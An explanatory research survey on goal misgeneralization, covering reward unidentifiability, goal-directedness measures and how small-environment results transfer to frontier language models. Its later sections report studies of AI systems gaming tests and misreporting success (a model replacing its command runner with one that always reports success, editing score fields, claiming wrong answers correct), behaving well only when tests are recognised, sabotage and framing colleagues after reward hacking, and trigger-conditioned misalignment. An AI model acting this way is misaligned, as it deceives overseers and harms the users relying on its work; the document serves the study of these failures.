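Representational unidentifiability arises because the same preferences can be written in many ways. Suppose four squares have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent that maximizes either set behaves the same way in every possible environment. No experiment can distinguish the two sets, and there is no need to. A constant reward is more of a problem because it makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour.

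Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments the researcher has observed. Amin and Singh's example is a gridworld in which the agent always takes a shortest path to square x and stays there. Square x may be the only rewarding square, or square y may also carry a smaller reward, so that the agent passes through y whenever this doesn't lengthen its route to x.

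To find out, the experimenter can move the walls. Suppose x is now 11 steps away, y is 4 steps away in another direction, and no other square is rewarding. If the agent goes to y and stays, y must be rewarding too. With a discount factor of 0.8, the choice also limits how small its reward can be:

0.8⁴ × R_y ≥ 0.8¹¹ × R_x, so R_y ≥ 0.8⁷ × R_x ≈ 0.21 × R_x

If the agent prefers x once x is only 10 steps away, R_y is at most 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 times R_x. Two arrangements of the walls are then enough to show that the reward at y is between 21% and 26% of the reward at x.

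Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely can estimate every square's reward this way, apart from the choice of scale. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. With a single 10 × 10 maze, their lowest error was still more than 5, on rewards that ranged from 0 to 10.

Langosco and colleagues point out that training can leave the same kind of ambiguity. Like Amin and Singh, they reduced it by changing the environment. In their CoinRun experiments, they first moved the coin and then changed the end wall.

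The proof assumes an agent that behaves optimally wherever the experimenter puts it, which a trained network may not do. An agent that uses only the green channel could not see a red object on a black background and would walk past it. An experimenter using this method would then conclude that the agent places no value on red objects. Inferring a goal from a real network's behaviour must therefore allow for the network's mistakes.

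### The agents-and-devices test

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) first ask whether a system is better described as having a goal at all. They call a system a device if it is better described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if it is better described by a function that it tries to maximize. A thermostat fits either description about equally well. It is far easier to describe a network that plays Go as trying to win than to list its weights.

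Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this distinction. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. They calculate its probability under two mixtures:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d), summed over possible devices d

Each η is a prior, the weight given to a reward function or device before any behaviour is observed. The first mixture gives the probability of the trajectory if the system were pursuing some unknown goal, and the second gives its probability if the system were following some unknown rule.

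"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" says that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ if the policy is an agent pursuing a goal, and p_dev(τ) is the probability of τ if the policy is a device that maps inputs to outputs without pursuing one. Given τ, the probability that the agent's goal is to maximize the reward function R is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R), where η_agt(R) is the prior probability of R.

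One experiment tested the definition in a 20 × 20 gridworld with four possible moves. The candidate goals were the accessible squares, all equally likely beforehand. For each goal, the agent model made a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device chose its move according to the kind of square in front of it.

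Suppose there are 400 candidate goals, and a run consists of 20 moves, each the only best move towards one particular square. Averaging over ε gives the run a probability of 1/21 under that goal. Multiplying by the prior of 1/400 gives 1/8,400, or a negative log-probability of about 9.0. Random movement would produce the same run with probability 0.25²⁰, or a negative log-probability of about 27.7. Lower is better, so the goal predicts the run far better than random movement does, even though nobody specified the goal beforehand.

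The researchers scored four kinds of trajectory:

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Printed probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets lost from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is:

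P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−log p_agt(τ) + log p_dev(τ)))

For the trajectory that goes to the wrong place, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, so the agent mixture makes that trajectory e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as likely as the device mixture does. Its reward is also low, so it meets both parts of the definition. The policy in the last row is just as clearly an agent, but it gets its reward, so it meets only the first part.

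For the capability failure, the device mixture is ahead by 72 − 69 = 3, a factor of about 20. The probability of an agent is then 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047, which is somewhat below the printed 0.0674 but gives the same classification. Rounding could explain the gap, since 72 and 69 are compatible with any difference between 2 and 4, and a difference of 2.63 would give the printed figure. Averaging the probabilities of separate trajectories, rather than calculating one probability from average logs, could also explain it.

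The margin of 3 is small because neither description fits the policy well. The lost policy moves at random for up to 50 steps unless it happens to reach its memorized path. Fifty random moves have a negative log-probability of 50 × log 4 = 69.3, so the device mixture probably did little better than chance.

This validation shows that the calculation gives sensible answers in clear cases. The researchers generated all the trajectories with scripts that imitate each kind of behaviour, and trained no network for the test.

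Less clear cases depend on which agents and devices the calculation includes. Orseau and colleagues scored a system that follows walls, which an observer might describe as wanting to avoid them. It scored 20.1 as a device and 45.6 as an agent, where lower is better, because the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts every move. An agent that runs right and jumps over obstacles could also fit a device description better, and CoinRun, which is best known for illustrating goal misgeneralization, would then not meet the formal definition of it. In another of their trajectories, the system heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. It scores 64.5 as a device, 92.1 as an agent with a fixed goal, and 30.3 as an agent that can change its goal.

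### Why nobody computes it in Procgen

In the gridworld, a program can list every candidate goal and work out the best move towards it from every square. A Procgen agent receives an image of 12,288 numbers, and its possible goals include moving in a direction, reaching an object, approaching a wall and any combination of these. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

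The researchers mention that one could avoid calculating the best moves by training a new agent on each candidate reward and observing its trajectories. At about 30 hours of computing time per agent, 400 candidates would take about 12,000 hours. The researchers would then still need to estimate the probability of one exact trajectory from samples of behaviour. In their Procgen experiments, they therefore relied on watching the agents, counting outcomes and altering the levels.

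### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a continuous score. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better a given goal predicts a policy's actions than random guessing does. If U is a function that scores outcomes and n actions are available at each step, the score of a policy π is:

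MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)) ]

The sum runs over the steps of an episode. The policy π_β models something that pursues U imperfectly, choosing action a in situation s more often the better it is for U. β sets how reliably it does so. At β = 0 it acts at random, and at very high β it almost always picks the best action. Of all the policies that do equally well on U, π_β is the most random (hence "maximum entropy"), so using it assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does on U.

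In the simplest example, a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting π_β also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

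A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. This matters when researchers compare an intended goal with a proxy. Suppose one branch of a fork leads to the corner, and an agent always takes it:

| Where the cheese is | Score for the corner | Score for the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the corner branch | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Equally often on either branch | 0.69 | 0 |
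| Always on the other branch | 0.69 | 0.69, as a goal to avoid |

The first row resembles training, where the two goals coincide. In the last row, every maze distinguishes the two goals, but the score cannot show whether the agent is seeking the corner or avoiding the cheese. Only the mixed set of mazes shows that the cheese makes no difference. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative when results are worse than random would mark avoidance, but this would still not show which description is right.

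When the goal is unknown, the method searches for the U that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a 4 × 10 gridworld with a cliff, using policies that were optimal for the reward. As they widened the rewarded area from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while the best score the search found stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The policies headed for the nearest rewarded squares, and a narrower goal predicted this better than the true reward did. The best-fitting goal can therefore differ from the true reward even when the agent's policy is optimal for that reward.

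They also prove that if an agent's actions can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. In such an environment, an agent that wants a key only for what it opens is indistinguishable from one that wants the key for its own sake. Adding keys that open nothing is one way to tell them apart.

The published tests of MEG cover small gridworlds, and MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to be difficult in larger environments. The result also depends on which outcomes researchers measure, since any policy that never varies its actions is perfectly goal-directed towards performing those actions. MEG describes behaviour only in the situations sampled. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might distinguish true goals from ones that coincide with them, but they leave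 this to later work.

### Separating the goal from ability and belief

A low score for the intended goal can mean that the system could not achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model with what its own abilities allow:

goal-directedness = (return achieved − random return) / (best return its abilities allow − random return)

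In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers first tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated how tall a tower it could build with errors of that size. If random choices give 15 cm, the model's accuracy would allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm, then its score is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choices.

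Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 did not make full use of their abilities, and often took too few measurements. Comparing what a model does with what it is able to do suits Shah and colleagues' stricter definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal. A low score does not show what goal the system was pursuing instead, or whether it had any goal.

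False beliefs are a further complication. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with public weights, in text gridworlds. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always collected it. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

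They then trained a second network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. In the ordinary navigation task, an average of 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many mistakes came from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a different goal. But some of the agreement must be chance, because two of the four moves are often both optimal. The reconstructed map is also only an estimate, and changing activations in a single layer did not reliably change what the model did.

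Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor mechanisms can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. Orseau and colleagues partly agree, describing their probability as subjective and dependent on the observer's priors. But many goal misgeneralization experiments don't need a general measure. Researchers can count how often an agent's route changes when the cheese moves, and the result is useful whether or not the agent "really" has a goal.

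### What a sound measurement needs

A sound measurement needs a baseline that ignores the goal, a check on competence, changes that separate rival proxies, training sets that vary in how many levels contradict the proxy, and many seeds. No experiment in the table clearly has all five. CoinRun comes close, but Langosco and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained many agents but did not vary how much of the training contradicted the proxy. A better design would improve the keys-and-chests experiment most.

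The keys-and-chests experiment lacks a baseline for how many spare keys an agent would pick up by accident. To measure this, a researcher could wait until the agent holds enough keys for the remaining chests, then make the other keys invisible in half of the test mazes. If the agent collects four spare keys per maze when they are visible and one when they are invisible, it went out of its way for about three of the four.

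To check the agent's competence, the researcher could run it in mazes with as many keys as chests and compare it with an agent trained where keys are plentiful. If the first agent leaves chests unopened even when it needs every key, its low return in the original test is partly due to a lack of skill.

To tell apart proxy goals that would explain the same behavior, the researcher has to change the environment again. Removing the last key from the maze would show whether the agent seeks only keys or goes on to seek the chests. The agent might also be drawn to any small object, which the researcher could test by adding one that cannot be picked up.

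A new test should vary the mix of training levels, as the later gridworld version of the game did. It should also vary the test mazes because, as the fork illustrates, seeking one goal looks the same as avoiding the other if the two goals always conflict.

By the earlier formula, a researcher needs 59 matching agents per training mix to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 20 training runs would produce an exception. Training them takes 1,770 hours of computing time in the original game, or about 39 hours in a maze small enough to train each agent in 40 minutes.

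## What small environments can and cannot show about frontier models

Training 59 agents on every mix of levels is feasible in a maze, but nobody is going to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, 59 times to count how often it learns the wrong goal. Researchers therefore use small agents as stand-ins. Experiments on language models give some idea of how well this works, because we can ask whether someone who knew only the coin and cheese experiments could have predicted each result.

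### Reasons to carry the results over

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the coin experiment in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review for policymakers, to explain how an AI system can draw the wrong general lesson from its training. They write that the agent went to the coin's original location. The permeable wall test shows that this isn't quite right, since the character kept moving right after passing that point. But the experiment still shows that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal, because the CoinRun agent didn't go for the coin. Somebody could still argue that the guarantee holds for large models, but they would have to explain how size removes an ambiguity in the training data.

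*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a system that learns from an evaluator may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training is correct. Like the first theorem about regret, this shows that the unwanted solution is consistent with the training, but not that training will produce it.

Small environments also avoid uncertainty about the reward, which made it hard to classify InstructGPT's grocery-store advice as goal misgeneralization or not. Shah and colleagues asked the researchers who had trained the model, who guessed that some raters would have scored such answers highly and others poorly. According to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the answer depends on whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, and such questions will get harder as systems grow more complex.

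Small environments also make it practical to repeat training many times. Researchers needed hundreds of agents to show that changing the random seed can reverse an agent's preference, and that a preference learned in the first stage of training can survive the second.

### Reasons for doubt

A maze agent starts from random weights, so any association it has between cheese and something else comes from its training in the maze. A language model has already been pretrained on a vast amount of text, in which cheating, for example, often appears alongside other bad behaviour. Rewarding the language model for one behaviour can therefore strengthen others that the training tasks never involve.

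A maze agent also has no concept of a designer, so it can't try to please or deceive one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer a set of isolated bugs once models can reason about how people evaluate them. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 has no counterpart in CoinRun. The CoinRun agent also takes no instructions, whereas a developer can give a language model instructions in plain words, which it may follow, misread or ignore.

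The standard test moves the coin to see what the agent will do, and it works partly because the agent cannot suspect it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Good behaviour in a test meant to reveal which goal a model has learned may therefore show only that the model recognized the test.

The experimenters also decide which goals can compete. Most designs allow two or three, and the results provide little evidence about goals that nobody thought to include. In 2022 a reader asked how much coaxing the published examples had needed, and Rohin Shah's reply gave an idea of how selective they were. He said that InstructGPT and the agent that followed a bad partner had needed none. The idea of making Gopher ask redundant questions had worked immediately, while the monster gridworld had taken considerable adjustment.

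Many other attempts never made it into the paper. In one, the team guessed that a language model trained to summarize news articles might learn that stating facts about the world was important, and would then invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model sometimes made up facts, but Shah recalled that it mostly behaved strangely rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal. One reader concluded that competent misgeneralization was not the default. The reply accepted this for the systems of the time, but not for more general and capable ones. Shah was writing from memory about models far weaker than today's, so the account is better evidence of how researchers chose their examples than of how current models behave.

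Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) propose in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that findings from a stand-in are more likely to apply to the real system if the stand-in acquires its behaviour in roughly the same way. By this standard, a maze agent is a poor stand-in for a frontier model, and a language model that learns to cheat on coding tasks is a much better one.

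### When cheating on code leads to sabotage

In the 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through either synthetic documents or hints in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on tasks from Anthropic's own training that these tricks could pass. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users in unrelated tests. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in many other situations.

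*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after safety training, the Anthropic models behaved well in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in some tests where they carried out tasks as agents.

The cheating is reward misspecification because the reward was faulty. The sabotage is closer to goal misgeneralization because even the faulty reward did not incentivize it.

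Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models and coding problems that had three loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most set-ups. When the models had only read about the loopholes in synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models did not. The Olmo runs gave these results:

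| Model and random seed | Average misalignment over six tests | Rate in the test of framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

The test of whether a model frames a colleague contributes 10.8 of the 12.8 points in the first row, so even the most misaligned of these models behaved well in most of the tests. The documents may also account for part of the effect, because Olmo 32B became more misaligned after training on them, before any reinforcement learning. The Anthropic researchers had not found this in their own model.

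In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) left out the documents, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wider variety of coding tasks, and let the models discover the loopholes. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS-120b even replaced the program that runs commands with one that always reports success. But neither became more misaligned in Anthropic's six tests, although both do become broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tune them on examples of insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov think the documents may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character.

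No one could have predicted from a coin experiment that cheating would lead to sabotage, because the connection between the two probably comes from text. Small environments did give reason to expect that results would differ between seeds.

### Changing what the behaviour means

If cheating spreads because of how the model interprets it, describing it differently in training should change how far it spreads. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then removing the instruction afterwards.

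In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the idea by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learns both habits. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" was added before every training example, with the same answers, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

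This is a case of underspecification, because with the instruction in place, the training data fit both "always answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to". The model can already follow the second rule, so it has little left to learn about Spanish. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model's general behaviour.

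The meaning of the instruction matters. In an experiment on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned the errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that left them out did not. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small model that Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a parallel test in which "Alice" wrote in capitals.

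Inoculation can also work in reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small Qwen models with an instruction that pointed to a loophole. The models exploited it almost every time in training, but almost never after the instruction was removed. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in the Anthropic experiment. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites evidence that inoculation protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

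After inoculation, the unwanted behaviour can return when the prompt resembles the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same unusual format as those answers. When the researchers inoculated models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, nine of ten almost never did so. Putting that instruction back in the prompt after training raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

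Training a model on its own answers reduces this problem. After training on its own deliberately false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. Both changes make the training more like Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which may be one reason inoculation worked well there.

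Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token, an entry in the model's vocabulary that users cannot type, and removed the token before deployment. In a test with reckless sports advice, a Qwen model given ordinary inoculation with added clean examples still gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when the English instruction was typed. After inoculation with the token, the same instruction produced misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. They conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. The method did not work for sycophancy or harassment.

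A coin experiment could have predicted part of this. An agent can tie a habit, such as running right, to any signal that always accompanies the habit in training, so it might run right only when the signal is present. But an agent that starts untrained has no prior understanding of the signal, so the experiment would not have shown that the signal's meaning matters.

Researchers could test this in a maze by first teaching agents that a blue border means "go to the corner" and that no border means "find the cheese". They would then train the agents with the cheese always in the corner, showing the border to only half of them. If inoculation works as Tan and colleagues suggest, the agents that trained with the border should be better than the others at finding the cheese elsewhere once the border is gone.

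### Rewarding good behaviour

Narrow training can also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained an OpenAI model on conversations that tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains. These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data. They trained the baseline model on only the usual data, with the same amount of computing power.

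| What replaced 5% of the data | Tests | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in twelve domains, rewarded for good traits | 53 | Better on 44, significantly on 30 |
| Health conversations only, rewarded for good traits | 19, none on health | Better on 17, significantly on 14 |
| Conversations in twelve domains, rewarded for general helpfulness | 10 | Not significantly better on any |

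The model in the first row improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points but did significantly worse on three tests. In the second row, training on health conversations raised the score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks from 0.136 to 0.400. The third row shows that the conversations alone weren't enough. With rewards for good traits, the same conversations led to significant improvements on seven of those ten tests.

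The model also refused in 23.9% of its responses to the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. The new model was still better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. It may also have become better at recognizing tests. On 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, where this is less likely to matter, it improved on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

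Results from small environments did not clearly predict whether a model trained to be honest only about health would be honest about other topics. "Be honest about health" fits that training as well as "be honest" does. Training with the reward in a limited region was enough to teach the intended goal in CoinRun but not in the maze, so someone could have cited CoinRun to predict general honesty or the maze to predict the opposite.

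Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that a language model's good traits are linked. Across OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests were weakly correlated, averaging about 0.11. A maze agent has no comparable set of traits before training.

The good behaviour also resisted later training. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the new model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while another model's fell by 0.36. This resembles the persistence of early preferences in the mazes. But the other model had not gone through reinforcement learning, so any long run of reinforcement learning might have produced the same resistance.

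### Four environments with loopholes

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) applies the controlled design of the small experiments to language models, which were trained in four environments, each with a deliberate flaw. The models often learned to exploit these flaws. They behaved safely only in situations that resembled tests, claimed that wrong answers were correct, copied text to raise an automatic score, or changed an editable score field.

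In some cases, performance on the ordinary task stayed the same or improved while the model relied more on the shortcut. Anyone familiar with CoinRun could have predicted that a good score can hide a shortcut. A CoinRun experiment could also have shown that an agent may behave differently when a visible cue marks a test. But nobody could have used such an experiment to predict false claims of success or edits to the score, because the CoinRun agent can't make claims or edit its score.

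The shortcuts carried over to other tasks to a limited extent, and other models learned them by training on a cheating model's outputs. In several cases, a shortcut learned through reinforcement learning was harder to remove than one learned by imitation, a comparison the coin and cheese experiments did not make. The study's rewards were faulty by design, so it provides more evidence about reward misspecification than about what a model learns from a correct reward.

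### Which kinds of claim carry over

Goal misgeneralization is also possible in frontier models, because the argument for it depends on ambiguous training data, which every large training run has. The same experimental method can be used on them too. Giving copies of o3 opposite beliefs about the grader serves the same purpose as moving the coin, and rewarding the same conversations for general helpfulness provides a baseline, as the invisible coin does.

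Some mechanisms seen in small environments appear in broadly similar form in frontier models. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when the researchers reworded one question to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers to that question were misaligned. The harmless recipes were not distinguishing, in the sense used for the mazes, because they fit both "be harmless" and "be harmful only when fish is involved". This suggests that adding harmless fish recipes would help more than adding more harmless recipes without fish.

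Small environments may not show how strong a mechanism will be in a frontier model. Early preferences could stay strong in the mazes, but when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, misaligned answers almost disappeared. Even with a prompt that resembled the coding tasks, only 0.41% of answers were misaligned.

Thresholds measured in small environments don't carry over to frontier models, since they differed even between gridworlds. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mix of 80% harmless conversations and 20% insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with a coding-style prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without one. A single percentage of good data can't describe this result, because the result depends on whether the good data contain the cue that triggers the bad behaviour.

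Failure rates do not carry over either. Even among language models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, average misalignment ranged from about zero to more than 12%. A commenter on the post by Yudelson and Ivanov said that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking had failed and were never published, which means the published rates may be too high. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to tell whether, or how, the tendencies of today's systems would lead to a loss of control in future ones.

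Small environments are least informative about which proxy a frontier model will learn. Even from one maze to another, agents differed in whether they favoured colour or shape. In language models, the proxy also depends on associations that nobody chose. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. A theory that predicts which goal a model learns would have to explain why the model associates bad taste with bad intentions. Maze agents cannot be used to study this association because they have no concept of taste or intentions.
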